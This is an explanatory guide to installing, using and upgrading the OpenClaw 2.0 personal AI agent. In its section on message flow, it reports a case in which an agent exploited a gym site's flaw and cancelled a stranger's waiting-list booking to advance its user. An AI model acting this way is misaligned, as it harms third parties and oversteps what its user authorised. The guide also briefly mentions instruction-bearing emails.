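# OpenClaw 2.0: installing, upgrading, sharing and securing the August 2026 release of the open-source AI agent

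## What OpenClaw is and what was released in August 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through a browser or messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started the project in November 2025, and the non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now looks after it. On 30 August 2026 the foundation released version 2026.8.1, which it calls OpenClaw 2.0 and describes as by far the project's largest update.

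Kyt Dotson (2026), in *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, compares the software to a digital secretary. Many people use it to sort their inbox and manage their calendar, and others use it to write code. Users supply their own language model, either from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic or one that runs on their own hardware. TechSpot, which lists the program for download on Mac, Windows and Linux, notes that OpenClaw keeps its stored data on the user's machine, but anyone who uses a hosted model still sends the text of each request to the company that hosts it.

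### How one message travels

In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, Hannes Rudolph (2026), the foundation's community manager, gives an example of what the agent is for. A user's brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad the user bought for their father. Instead of searching their email for the receipt, the user tells the agent that the brother has just written and asks it to find the answer and send it to him. Suppose the user types this request into Telegram.

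In OpenClaw, a channel is a messaging service, such as Telegram, through which people talk to the agent. TechSpot counts 29. Messages go from the channel to the Gateway, the always-running OpenClaw process that holds sessions, credentials and settings and connects models, tools and messaging apps. A Telegram text and a WhatsApp voice note have little in common technically, so the Gateway uses a separate adapter for each channel. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the adapter turns each message into a standard object with a sender, a body, attachments and some details about the channel. OpenClaw transcribes voice notes at this stage, before the message reaches the model. According to OpenClaw's README, an unknown sender of a direct message must by default go through pairing, in which someone approves a code on the Gateway's side.

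The Gateway then finds the message's session, which is one continuing conversation or task with an agent, together with its settings. All the work that a message sets off is called a run. According to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation that describes the software as of autumn 2026, each session carries out one run at a time, which prevents conflicts over the same tools or history. If the user sends a second message while the agent is still searching, a channel setting determines whether that message steers the current run, waits its turn, joins other waiting messages or interrupts the run.

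Before calling the model, OpenClaw assembles a system prompt, the text that the model receives ahead of the conversation. It contains OpenClaw's base instructions, material from the available skills and a few context files. A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task, and users can write their own or use other people's. The context files hold what the agent should know in every conversation. According to OpenClaw's playful history of the project, Steinberger's agent has separate files for its identity, its operating instructions and information about Steinberger.

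The model can act only by outputting a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. For the iPad request, one call might be an email search for "iPad receipt". OpenClaw checks the arguments against the format the tool expects, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another call or an answer. The iPad request needs at least two calls, one to find the receipt and one to send the iMessage. Plugins, which are add-on code for OpenClaw, can inspect a call before it runs and block it. Tools in the main session run directly on the host computer unless someone configures a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach.

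The user doesn't specify these steps, and the model's choices can be surprising. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that was using an Australian gym's booking site. The agent had found that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person who was first on the waiting list. The cancellation succeeded, and the agent told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third.

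Once the model has written its answer, the Gateway sends it back through Telegram. OpenClaw tracks messages the agent has already sent with a tool, so that the user does not receive the same confirmation twice. A direct request must get a visible answer, and if the model keeps returning nothing, OpenClaw reports an error. In group chats, an operator can let the agent stay silent when nobody has addressed it. By default, OpenClaw allows each attempt by a model 48 hours, but it stops waiting for a cloud model that sends nothing for two minutes, or a self-hosted one that sends nothing for five.

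OpenClaw saves the messages and tool calls in the session's transcript, and the next message in that session continues from this record. A run must hold a claim on the transcript to write to it, so an older run cannot add stale text after a newer one replaces it. When the history grows too long for the model, OpenClaw summarises it, which the documentation calls compaction.

### Who else connects to the Gateway

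An operator is a person with authenticated access to run or configure a Gateway. Operators can work from the command line, a desktop app or the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser app. OpenClaw's *Control UI* states that the Gateway serves this browser app, by default on port 18789. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the Gateway listens by default at 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. People who want to connect from another machine have to set up remote access, preferably through a private network.

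Phones and other computers can also join as nodes, which are devices whose camera, screen recording or location the agent can use. Every operator client and node presents a device identity when it connects, and new devices need approval. The Gateway can automatically approve a program on its own machine. Each machine runs one Gateway, which is the only process there that may open the WhatsApp connection.

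A single interface covers all of this. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* lists status, channels, models, chat, sessions and approvals among the things clients can reach through it, within the role and scope they declare when they connect. An operator with a wide scope therefore controls nearly the whole installation, including the accounts the agent uses. This design predates August 2026, and OpenClaw 2.0 kept it.

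### From a WhatsApp relay to a foundation

OpenClaw has changed its name several times, and Willison (2026) wrote a small tool to trace the changes from the first line of the project's README. The first commit, on 24 November 2025, introduced "Warelay", a command-line program for relaying WhatsApp messages. On 3 December the name became CLAWDIS and the description became a WhatsApp gateway for AI agents. The description added Telegram five days later, and by 19 December it read "Personal AI Assistant". The project became Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Guides that mention Clawdbot or Moltbot are about the same software.

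Steinberger's agent was called Clawd until it was renamed in late January, after Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked for a new name on trademark grounds. According to OpenClaw, the switch to Moltbot was rushed through early one morning, and automated accounts seized an abandoned user name within seconds. The new name was unpopular and lasted three days. Within minutes of the change to OpenClaw, scammers were selling a cryptocurrency token under that name.

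According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger's earlier company, PSPDFKit, dates to 2011, when he worked on displaying PDF files on iPads during a six-month wait for an American work visa. He ran the company for 13 years and says its code ended up on more than a billion devices.

OpenClaw's popularity took off at about the time of its last two names. In mid-February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the founder of AI.com, who had paid $70 million for that web address and was promoting an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. The founder said OpenClaw had gone viral two weeks earlier. Willison thought the AI.com product looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a name, but found it remarkable that an open-source project had attracted so much hype so fast. Willison's post also includes the later news that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer OpenClaw to a new independent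 foundation.

By mid-2026 the foundation was established as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt American non-profit. In the post introducing it, OpenClaw named ten full-time staff, six of them in engineering, and promised to keep the software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor. In the same post, OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" (the project's nickname for users' agents) a week, but did not explain how the foundation counts them.

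OpenAI does not own OpenClaw and has committed itself to keeping the project open and independent. But it is a major donor, and it employs Steinberger, who still makes the decisions about OpenClaw, "especially the technical ones", while leading an OpenAI team called Claw Labs that works on shared product improvements. The licence is probably a firmer safeguard of the project's independence than OpenAI's commitment, because users who disliked the foundation's direction could copy the existing code and carry on without the foundation.

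### Why version 2026.8.1 is called 2.0

OpenClaw's version numbers consist of the year, the month and a running number. The release of 30 August 2026 is therefore 2026.8.1, and the one before it, which OpenClaw (2026) dates to 13 July, is 2026.7.1. The project named the August release "2.0" because of its size, but the name is not part of the version number, so anyone who checks an installation for "2.0" will not find it. OSV's *CVE-2026-41916*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, lists five test versions numbered 2.0.0-beta1 to 2.0.0-beta5, but these predate OpenClaw's date-based numbering and are unrelated to the August release.

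"Accidentally" in the announcement's title refers to how the release grew. Rudolph writes that the team set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, and found that doing this properly required cleaning up the rest of the code too. The team was also growing, and the work had outgrown both the code's foundations and the release process, so the developers reworked the two together. OpenClaw had put out 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, before going nearly seven weeks without one. The resulting release had 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes).

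This account comes from the project itself, and TechSpot (2026) repeats it without adding independent evidence, but it is consistent with the release notes. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), part of those notes, classes more than a third of the changes as internal work such as tests, refactoring and release tooling, as one would expect if a cleanup had spread. The July release notes already announce major overhauls of the Control UI and of onboarding, so the two original projects were deliberate and well under way before the long gap began, although how far they spread was unplanned.

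Setup now looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models that the user already has, and the rebuilt Control UI opens into a conversation. Several people can watch, join or take over a shared cloud session with its context intact. Stored sessions move into SQLite, a database engine that runs inside a program and keeps each database in a local file. This move matters a good deal to anyone upgrading, though Rudolph does not mention it. Dotson also reports a search through past conversations, widgets that users can pin to dashboards, and tighter controls on who can trigger the agent and what it can reach, which early installations badly needed. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to memory, skills, automations and plugins.

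### The current version

OpenClaw 2.0 is no longer the newest version. Its immediate successor, 2026.8.2, added a companion app for Linux desktops and four new themes for the Control UI, and let users keep their main conversation docked beside the page they are working on, according to OpenClaw (2026). Version 2026.9.4 added a way to restore the previous version after some failed updates and collected plugins in one workspace. Version 2026.10.5, a large October release with 2,250 pull requests, refreshed the sidebar and added saved versions and an undo command to Skill Workshop, the feature for creating and revising skills.

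In early December 2026, the newest version TechSpot lists is 2026.11.8, a patch release of 210 pull requests, most of them aimed at making chats, updates, models and automations more reliable. Since version 2026.11.5, released shortly before it, queued messages survive a Gateway restart. Also since that version, a message that arrives while the agent is busy in the new personal mode either steers the current work or waits quietly, whereas previously the user might have had to send it again.

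## Installing OpenClaw and reaching a first conversation

In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Getting started* listed an API key as something new users needed. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a company's models at the key owner's expense. Many people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude have never bought one. OpenClaw 2.0 instead starts with whatever AI access is already on the computer. Rudolph writes that the team cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of initial setup, so that people can finish configuring OpenClaw by talking to their agent.

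A fresh install therefore has a fixed order: install the program, find a model, test it, save it, and open a chat. Later versions keep this order, but some screens have changed.

### Installing the program

The simplest way to install OpenClaw on a Mac is with the app. If someone opens it from the Downloads folder, it offers to move itself into Applications, where updates and launch at login work properly. The user then chooses whether to use a Gateway on that Mac or on another machine. OpenClaw 2.0 fixed many Mac problems, several of which came from the app not waiting long enough, for example while the macOS prompt for local network permission was still open.

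Windows users can install Windows Hub, a desktop app with signed installers for x64 and Arm64 processors. Hub updates separately from the rest of OpenClaw, so the standalone download can be newer than the copy that comes with a release. There is also a PowerShell installer, and some people prefer to run OpenClaw in WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends WSL for skills that need Linux, but describes native Windows as often simpler and better at connecting to Windows apps. On PowerShell 5.1, harmless warnings from the package manager npm could stop the PowerShell installation until OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) fixed the problem in September.

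On Linux, one command downloads and runs the installer, which also works on a Mac. The installer adds Node.js, the runtime that OpenClaw needs, if the machine has no suitable version. Since 2.0, it also makes the `openclaw` command available in new terminal windows, so users don't have to edit startup files. The desktop companion from version 2026.8.2 needs an x86-64 machine and comes as a .deb package or an AppImage.

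Old machines may no longer meet OpenClaw's requirements. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* (2026) tightened the Node.js requirement because some builds could cut off text stored in SQLite. Users who run OpenClaw through Node.js on macOS 11 to 13.4 need a newer host, as do those who rely on the official installer on 32-bit ARM Linux.

Phones connect to a Gateway that is already running. The 2.0 apps for iPhone and Android offer QR code pairing first and show whether the phone has full or limited access. A phone that connects to another machine without encryption always gets limited access.

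### Finding a model and testing it

In version 2.0, setup can reuse sign-ins from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), ChatGPT or the Claude command-line tool. It can also accept an API key, or find models in Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run language models on the user's computer.

In the guided flow, as OpenClaw documents it after version 2026.9.3, OpenClaw presents the credentials it finds as a list of choices. The user picks one, and OpenClaw sends the model a real request. If the model answers, OpenClaw saves that model and its credential. If not, it shows the error and returns to the list, without trying another provider on its own. A failed attempt leaves any earlier configuration in place.

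Setup tests the model before saving the choice because having a credential doesn't mean the model will work. The sign-in may have expired, the account may lack access to the chosen model, or Ollama may be running without a usable model. If setup saved first, the user might discover the problem only after connecting Telegram, when it would be hard to tell whether the model or the channel was at fault. Saving first is also risky for people who rerun setup. Version 2.0 fixed a bug in which a failed retry overwrote a working setup.

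A model also has to be working first because, in the new design, it handles much of the remaining setup. The setup assistant needs a model to run, so it cannot fix a missing one.

One successful answer shows only that the connection works at that moment. The model may still be poor at using tools, or the account may run out of its allowance the next day. A model supplied by a workspace plugin may also fail the test but still work in the agent, because the test runs outside the agent's workspace.

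OpenClaw has changed how much the user must confirm during setup. Version 2026.9.1 introduced Quick Start, which could reuse tested access and open the browser app after a single choice. Version 2026.9.3 then required people to choose a provider explicitly. According to OpenClaw's current *Getting started*, users with usable access again only have to choose Quick start, then answer a question about running in the background. Quick start finds a Claude Code or Codex login or an API key, tests it, saves it and opens the browser app. It skips the step where the user approves the connection, according to OpenClaw's *CLI setup reference*. Custom setup is safer for someone whose laptop holds both an employer's account and a private one, because Quick start may run the agent on the wrong account.

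### Subscription, API key or local model

| | Subscription | API key | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Regular fee, usually with a usage limit | Payment by use, so long tasks cost more | No fee per request, but the user pays for hardware and electricity |
| Privacy | The provider receives the text of each request | The provider receives the text of each request | The text sent to the model stays on the user's hardware |
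| Hardware | Any machine that can run OpenClaw | Any machine that can run OpenClaw | At least 8 GiB of memory for the smallest recommended model |
| Likely failure | Expired sign-in or exhausted allowance | Invalid key, no credit or an unexpected bill | Failed test or very slow replies |

For most people who already pay for ChatGPT or Claude, using that subscription is the easiest way to start. As of version 2026.9.3, OpenClaw supports OpenAI subscriptions, an existing sign-in to Claude's command-line tool, a long-lived token from that tool, and eligible SuperGrok or X Premium accounts. The project prefers the Claude sign-in for local use of Anthropic's models and recommends the subscription route for most xAI users.

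This list shows what OpenClaw can connect to, but each provider's terms determine whether it permits the use, and those terms can change without an OpenClaw release. OpenAI is probably the least likely to object because it funds the foundation and employs Steinberger, but that is a guess based on its interests, not its terms. Anyone who plans to leave an agent running all day on a personal subscription should check the current terms first and keep a second way of supplying a model in case the provider withdraws access. An existing sign-in on the machine can also stop being usable. In 2.0, for example, OpenClaw stopped extracting credentials from Google's Gemini command-line tool and routed Google setup through supported authentication.

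A subscription may also lack the model that setup selects by default. New OpenAI setups defaulted to GPT-5.6 in the August release and to GPT-6 Astra by 2026.9.3. If an account does not offer GPT-5.6, the user has to select GPT-5.5, because OpenClaw will not silently switch to an older model.

API keys avoid the question of whether a consumer subscription covers an agent, and they are better suited to unattended servers. But by default, OpenClaw saves a key as plain text in a database on the machine, where any program that can read the file can copy it. Users can instead save a reference, such as the name of an environment variable, and keep the key elsewhere. Setting a spending limit in the provider's account is also sensible, since an agent can make many model calls for one request.

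Local models are the most private option, but users can lose that advantage by accident because Ollama also offers models that run in the cloud. OpenClaw's setup offers a choice between "Cloud + Local" and "Local only". Only the second keeps model requests on the user's own hardware. Web searches and Telegram messages leave the machine with either option.

Someone without Ollama or LM Studio can let OpenClaw install and manage llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. In the August release, the default model was Gemma 4 if the computer had enough memory. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), setup recommends a model based on the memory, graphics hardware and free disk space of the computer that runs the Gateway. It identifies that computer and shows the download size before asking to proceed, which helps when the user has opened setup from a different machine. It also gives the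 model a shorter list of tools, since small models struggle with long ones. On a Gateway with several agents, this can affect the other agents, so the user should check their settings afterwards.

Even a model that fits may be too slow for a chat. Without graphics acceleration, a reply can take several minutes, though that might be tolerable for a background job such as checking email.

### Opening the first chat

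On a computer with a screen, setup opens the Control UI in the browser. It waits up to 60 seconds for the browser to connect and then gives that browser a lasting administrator credential, so setup should not be run on a borrowed computer.

On a server without a screen, setup prints a link to the Control UI and a command for an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes the server's private port reachable from the user's own computer. The user runs the command and opens the link on that computer. Setup waits up to five minutes, then falls back to a chat in the terminal. As of version 2026.9.1, each Quick Start link works only once, which limits the damage if someone else finds it in a terminal log. To sign in to a model provider, the user starts the sign-in on the server, opens the displayed address in a local browser, and then either pastes a code back into the terminal or approves a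 short code on the provider's page.

The Gateway must also keep running after the terminal closes. The first version of Quick Start ran it in the terminal until the user pressed Ctrl+C, and didn't set up the background service. The current version asks whether to keep OpenClaw running in the background. On a Mac, the standard service needs a logged-in user. On Linux, the full setup wizard tries to change a system setting so that the Gateway keeps running after the user logs out.

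If an installation script deliberately skips starting the service, setup can exit successfully with no reachable Gateway. Only the health report in setup's output shows this, so administrators who script the installation should not rely on the exit status.

Once the chat is open, the user can configure skills and web search through the setup conversation, then optionally add a messaging channel. Previously, a new user might have had to create a Telegram bot before knowing whether the agent was useful.

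Some setup steps still happen outside the chat. To connect a channel, the user can type `open channel wizard for telegram` in the setup conversation, and OpenClaw opens a separate terminal form that hides the secret as the user enters it. To change the model provider, the user must leave the conversation and run `openclaw onboard`. Users who prefer to answer every question in one sitting can still run the older step-by-step wizard with `openclaw onboard --classic`. Its model test is optional, so it can continue without working AI. Since version 2026.9.3, guided setup can also finish without AI, which suits users who want to start their own model server afterwards. In NVIDIA's walkthrough, the user chooses Quick start, skips the provider, then starts the model server and connects it.

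### When setup fails

The 2.0 release notes list more than 120 fixes just for connecting a model. The number is high partly because OpenClaw supports many providers, but it also suggests that new users are most likely to get stuck at this step.

A local model may download completely and still fail its test. In the August release, the user then sees no "Start chatting" button, because the supported screens show it only after that exact model has passed. Version 2026.9.2 made the test stricter by requiring the model to answer and also use a tool to read a real file. If the model runs out of time, the error now names the check that failed. A model that times out on the first check is probably too large for the machine. One that answers promptly but cannot read the file would be of little use as an agent, even if it chats well. After either failure, OpenClaw keeps the previously selected model.

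Expired sign-ins are harder to spot because they often happen weeks after setup has succeeded. During setup, an expired sign-in produces an error and returns the user to the list of providers. Later on, the user stops getting answers. Since version 2026.9.3, a run that fails before any reply leaves a notice in the conversation that remains after the page reloads. According to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), version 2026.11.3 stops a stalled provider sign-in at the run's deadline. It also reports when OpenClaw cannot read a stored credential. Previously, OpenClaw treated an unreadable credential as missing, which could have led people to create a new key when the old one was fine. The usual remedy for an expired sign-in is to run `openclaw onboard` and sign in again.

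The August release refuses to install if the user configures the Gateway to listen on a network, perhaps to reach it from a phone, without setting a secret (a password or token). Anyone on that network could otherwise operate the agent. The installation stops before it changes anything, so a previous working setup survives. The user can add a secret, or go back to the local address and connect through an SSH tunnel. By version 2026.9.3, local setup generates a secret by default, so people should see this refusal mainly when they have turned authentication off themselves. The check covers only authentication, so a Gateway with a password can still be exposed more widely than its owner intended.

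Several later fixes dealt with misleading screens or missing options:

- Version 2026.8.2 showed what a required plugin could do before the user activated a model that depended on it.
- Version 2026.9.1 restored custom and local providers in guided setup, including those that need no API key. It also stopped the Mac app from presenting elapsed time as a progress percentage.
- Version 2026.9.3 repaired file ownership in Docker installations and let setup continue on Macs whose owners manage the Gateway separately.

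For other problems, the current version has `openclaw triage`. It runs health checks without changing the installation and writes a description of the problem that leaves out secrets and raw chats. It then offers to pass the description to a coding agent on the machine. Nothing leaves the computer until the user picks an agent. Users who prefer to read the findings themselves can run `openclaw doctor`.

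### From an empty laptop to the school emails

Rudolph's first example of a useful workflow is an agent that checks an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message about anything important, such as homework due or an activity to prepare for. Suppose a parent who pays for ChatGPT wants to set this up on a new Mac.

The parent runs the installer, which adds Node.js and starts setup, then chooses Quick start. A new laptop has no Codex login or API key for setup to find, so the shortcut does not apply and setup moves on to the manual list of providers. The parent picks the OpenAI subscription and signs in through the browser. OpenClaw tests the model and saves the connection, and the remaining steps include installing the background service. The Control UI then opens and the parent can send a first message. The whole process takes about five minutes by OpenClaw's estimate,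 though signing in to a provider can take longer.

The next step is to connect Telegram, which the OpenClaw project calls the fastest channel to set up because it needs only a bot token. The parent creates a bot through BotFather, Telegram's own account for creating bots, and enters the token in the channel wizard. When the parent messages the bot, it replies with a pairing code, which the parent approves on the laptop by running `openclaw pairing approve telegram` followed by the code. By default, direct messages from every channel continue the agent's main session, so the parent can begin a request on the laptop and follow it up by phone. A second parent who pairs with the bot would share that conversation unless one of them changes the setting that keeps each person's conversation separate.

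Rudolph does not explain how to connect the inbox, which is likely to be the slowest part. The agent needs a skill or plugin that can read the mail service, with its own sign-in. Read-only access is enough for this job and safer, because anyone can send an email containing text that the model might treat as an instruction.

The parent can ask in ordinary language for the agent to check the inbox every afternoon for messages from the school's address and send a Telegram message about anything that is due or needs preparation. The parent should test this on an old school email before relying on it, and should also ask for a short message on days when there is nothing to report. The agent cannot check email while the laptop is asleep or if its sign-in breaks, and without the daily message, the parent could not tell either problem from a quiet week at school.

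## Using the rebuilt browser app

The parent who set up the school emails could keep using only Telegram, but it shows only what the agent sends. The parent needs the Control UI to see which emails the agent opened or to find a conversation from last month.

In early 2026, this browser app was a settings dashboard with a chat page. In Willison's February screenshot, "Chat" is one entry in a sidebar otherwise full of channels, scheduled jobs, skills, nodes and configuration. OpenClaw described the app in its documentation at the time as a control UI for "chat, nodes, config". But most people, as Rudolph explains, first encounter OpenClaw in the browser and have their first conversation there, and a list of scheduled jobs is a poor introduction for them.

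The rebuilt app opens into a conversation and keeps files, approvals and live work beside it. InfoQ describes this as a change from a secondary control surface to a primary interface. Settings now have their own full-page area, where users can search for individual controls. One settings page shows the quota, balance and spending that each model provider reports, which helps users notice when an agent is running up large charges.

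### Starting and steering a conversation

A new chat in OpenClaw 2.0 opens with a setup screen where the user chooses the agent, the model, the folder and the computer that should do the work. Previously, it opened blank and used whatever defaults were active. For programming, the setup screen can also create a Git worktree, a separate working copy of a repository, so that the agent's edits don't collide with the user's own.

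If a session fails to start on a remote machine, the prompt and attachments stay on screen. The user can retry, or first check whether the prompt arrived. OpenClaw holds back later messages until it confirms whether the prompt arrived, because sending it twice could make the agent repeat the job.

In the browser app, follow-up messages steer the current run by default, but users can instead queue, edit and reorder them. Users can also type `/btw` to open a side chat for questions unrelated to the current step. According to OpenClaw's September manual, the side chat can read the session's history and the agent's workspace without interrupting the main run. Its answers come from a utility model, usually a small one used for minor jobs such as writing titles. The exchange never enters the main history and disappears when the Gateway restarts, so instructions for the main agent belong in the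 main chat.

Rewind takes a conversation back to the point before an earlier message and returns that message to the text box for editing. It doesn't undo the agent's actions, such as changing files or sending email. Fork starts a new session from the same point and leaves the original unchanged, so it is better for trying a different approach.

Version 2026.8.2 added a docked main conversation called Home. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2*, pressing Cmd/Ctrl+Shift+H opens it at the right or bottom of the page. OpenClaw can add a snapshot of the current work as context, which the user can preview or remove. In the same version, pressing Cmd/Ctrl+Enter on the New Session page starts a session in the background, and a notice lets the user open it when it finishes.

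### Checking and approving the work

While the agent works, the chat pairs each tool call with its result and shows file changes as short before-and-after comparisons. When the turn ends, these details collapse into a "Worked for" line that the user can expand, but unresolved errors and pending approvals stay visible. An approval request appears in the conversation that caused it, and the rest of the app shows an unobtrusive indicator. Closing the list of requests leaves them pending.

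The file panel lets an administrator open and edit existing text files beside the chat. If the agent changes the file in the meantime, OpenClaw reports a conflict instead of saving over the newer version. The administrator can then load the agent's version or overwrite it. The editor cannot create or delete files, and the September manual gives a size limit of 256 KiB.

A separate panel shows Git changes but does not let the user edit them. In the August release, its button for creating a pull request only took the user to GitHub. By September, OpenClaw had added a button that publishes the branch as a draft pull request and returns the link.

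The app also has a browser panel. Someone building a website can open a page in it, mark a broken button on a screenshot and attach the screenshot to the conversation. The panel needs administrator access and a Gateway that supports it. Users should check the screenshot for private information before sending it.

### Following long jobs

For longer work, the agent can use a tool to maintain a progress card, which holds a plan of up to 50 steps, a short note, or both. Each step is pending, in progress or completed, and only one can be in progress at a time. Every update replaces the whole card. The Gateway stores the card with the session, so a reloaded page fetches the latest version instead of reconstructing it from the transcript. OpenClaw reserves cards for substantial work with at least two meaningful steps, so a quick question shouldn't produce one.

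The model writes the card, so a step marked complete reflects the model's own judgement. The user should still check the tool results or changed files before relying on it. In a later release, OpenClaw retires a conversation's old cards after a successful reset so that they don't show progress on abandoned work.

The Tasks tab lists work that continues outside the current agent's main reply, often through subagents, which are extra agents it starts for parts of a job. As of September, each running task has a timer, a count of tool uses, the name of the tool in use and a stop button. Selecting a task opens its transcript. Users can read a subagent's session but have to open the parent session to reply. A separate Tasks page covers all agents, and the iPhone and Android apps also show task history.

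Stopping the main run should also stop its subagents, but some may keep running. OpenClaw then reports an incomplete cancellation, and the user should stop the rest from the Tasks tab. An agent that looks idle in the main chat may still have a subagent editing files.

OpenClaw also has an observer that condenses a running session into a headline and can alert the user when the session is stuck or needs an answer. According to the September manual, it is on by default. Its fuller summaries need a utility model, so people who pay for each request may want to turn them off.

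### Finding earlier conversations

The Control UI has separate searches for sessions and for the messages in them:

- The command palette, which opens with Cmd+K on a Mac, finds active sessions across agents.
- The quick filter on the Sessions page looks at names, models, run status and goals, and can include archived sessions.
- "Search transcripts" looks through the text of the messages.

If the parent once asked about a dentist's appointment in a conversation that OpenClaw titled "Plans for Thursday", the first two searches would probably miss it, but "Search transcripts" would find the word "dentist". Choosing a quick filter first does not narrow the results of this search. Since 2.0, a session's history remains searchable after a reset.

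The app keeps a limited, unencrypted copy of recent conversations in the browser profile so that it can show them quickly. On a shared computer, anyone else with access to that profile could read them. Version 2.0 also has an Incognito mode, which saves no transcript to disk and holds the messages in the Gateway's memory until the Gateway restarts. The model provider still receives the messages, and any files the agent writes remain.

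### Sessions from other coding agents

OpenClaw's session catalogue lists sessions from the coding agents Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi. These sessions can be on the Gateway's computer or on an eligible paired one. Each transcript stays with the agent that created it, so what the user can do with a session depends on that agent.

Codex sessions are the most flexible. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, an idle session on the Gateway's computer can branch into a new chat, but an active one must finish its turn first. On a paired computer, an administrator can continue an idle session if that machine permits the necessary commands. The new messages go to the original Codex thread, so there is no separate copy to fall back on. Users can archive only sessions on the Gateway's computer, and they must first confirm that no other Codex program is using them.

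To continue a Claude Code session from a paired computer, OpenClaw imports a limited part of the history into a new session, then runs each turn on that computer in the original folder. The original transcript stays unchanged. The new session does not accept attachments, including images, and it lacks the Gateway's skills, so some things that work in an ordinary OpenClaw session may not work there. Claude Desktop entries on paired computers are view-only. Claude entries on a Mac paired through OpenClaw's Mac app are also view-only because the app does not yet offer the command needed to run them.

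OpenClaw is inconsistent about whether users can resume OpenCode and Pi sessions. In the 2.0 release notes, it calls both catalogues view-only, but the list of changes further down includes resuming these sessions in the terminal and continuing them from the catalogue. The separate documentation on catalogues also calls them read-only. Users can count on reading OpenCode and Pi sessions, but they should test resuming one before relying on it.

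### Building dashboards and widgets

Each session can have a dashboard, a grid of widgets that the agent builds on request. A widget is a small web app, such as a chart or a timetable. The parent could ask for one that lists this week's homework. The agent shows it in the chat first, and the parent can then pin it to the dashboard or ask the agent to do so. Each widget keeps its name, so when the parent asks for an updated homework list, the agent can replace the contents without moving anything else.

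An example widget from OpenClaw shows a revenue chart with buttons that switch between bars and a trend line. The buttons work inside the widget without calling the model, so they respond immediately and cost nothing to use. Users can drag and resize widgets or spread them over several tabs.

A widget that only displays something needs no approval and has no network access. Widgets do need permission to fetch data from a website, read the Gateway's data, start a scheduled job or send messages to the agent without asking each time. The session's permission mode determines how these requests are handled. The user decides in Guarded mode and an AI reviewer decides in Workspace mode, while Full access grants requests immediately and Read only rejects them. Permission covers only the exact code that was approved, so an agent in Guarded mode cannot get a harmless weather card approved and later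 use that permission for different code. Under Full access, the new code gets permission automatically.

Resetting the conversation keeps the dashboard, but deleting the session deletes it. People who used the older, experimental Workspaces plugin should copy their documents and data before running `openclaw doctor --fix`, which deletes the old Workspaces data without converting it into dashboards.

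OpenClaw's *Session Dashboards* describes a July design in which pinning a widget made the dashboard the main view and moved the chat to the side. By September, pinning a first widget opened the dashboard in a side panel, which the user could swap with the chat. This seems the better default, since pinning one small chart no longer displaces the conversation. Version 2026.9.1 can also draw diagrams inside chat answers from Mermaid, a text format for flowcharts and similar drawings.

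### How much faster the app starts

In OpenClaw's test, the rebuild cut the time the app took to open a default chat from about 1.6 seconds to 575 milliseconds, and the number of requests for JavaScript files from 140 to 45. The test used a stand-in for the real Gateway and a 50-millisecond delay over HTTP/1.1, an older version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages.

Most of the time saved probably comes from making fewer requests. With HTTP/1.1, a browser usually opens about six connections to a server at once, so 140 requests take about 24 rounds and 45 take eight. At 50 milliseconds a round, the 16 fewer rounds account for roughly 0.8 of the 1.0 seconds saved. People who run the browser on the same computer as the Gateway have almost no delay per request and may notice little difference. Someone using a phone far from home could save more than a second.

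The test leaves out much of what makes a real installation slow. A real Gateway may have to read long histories, list hundreds of sessions and load plugins while running agents. Real connections vary in speed and sometimes drop data. The figures also exclude the model's reply, which often takes longer than opening the page. OpenClaw worked on some of these problems, for example by stopping hidden panels from fetching data, but the start-up test does not measure the benefit.

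Version 2026.9.1 made switching between sessions faster in further tests. OpenClaw warns that these used controlled local conditions and artificially large session lists, so users may not see the same gains. It also reports that the message box took slightly longer to become ready when Chat was already warm.

The same release also introduced a problem for people who use screen readers. OpenClaw shortened the tooltips on the buttons for pinning and unpinning sessions, and screen readers read that text aloud as the buttons' names. Someone moving through the sidebar may now hear "pin" without hearing which session the button would pin. OpenClaw listed the problem as unresolved when it shipped the release.

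## Moving old sessions into SQLite and going back

Upgrading to OpenClaw 2.0 from July's version 2026.7.1 or earlier moves every saved conversation from ordinary files into SQLite databases. OpenClaw keeps the original files, so users can return to an older version, but that version won't show sessions started since the upgrade. However, OpenClaw's backup command leaves out the original conversation files.

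### How OpenClaw used to store sessions

Before 2.0, each agent had a folder for its sessions. The ClawHub page for *Session History Enhanced*, a community-made skill, shows that the folder held an index, `sessions.json`, and one `.jsonl` transcript file per session. JSONL is a text format with one record per line, so OpenClaw could save a message by adding a line. OpenClaw used lock files to stop two processes from writing to the same transcript at once.

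These files were easy to read and copy, but saving one message could require changing two of them. If the computer lost power after OpenClaw wrote to the transcript but before it updated the index, the two files no longer matched. If the power failed halfway through writing a line, the last record was unreadable. Long histories were also slow to search, because a program had to read the whole index to find one session and open the transcripts one by one to find a word in a message.

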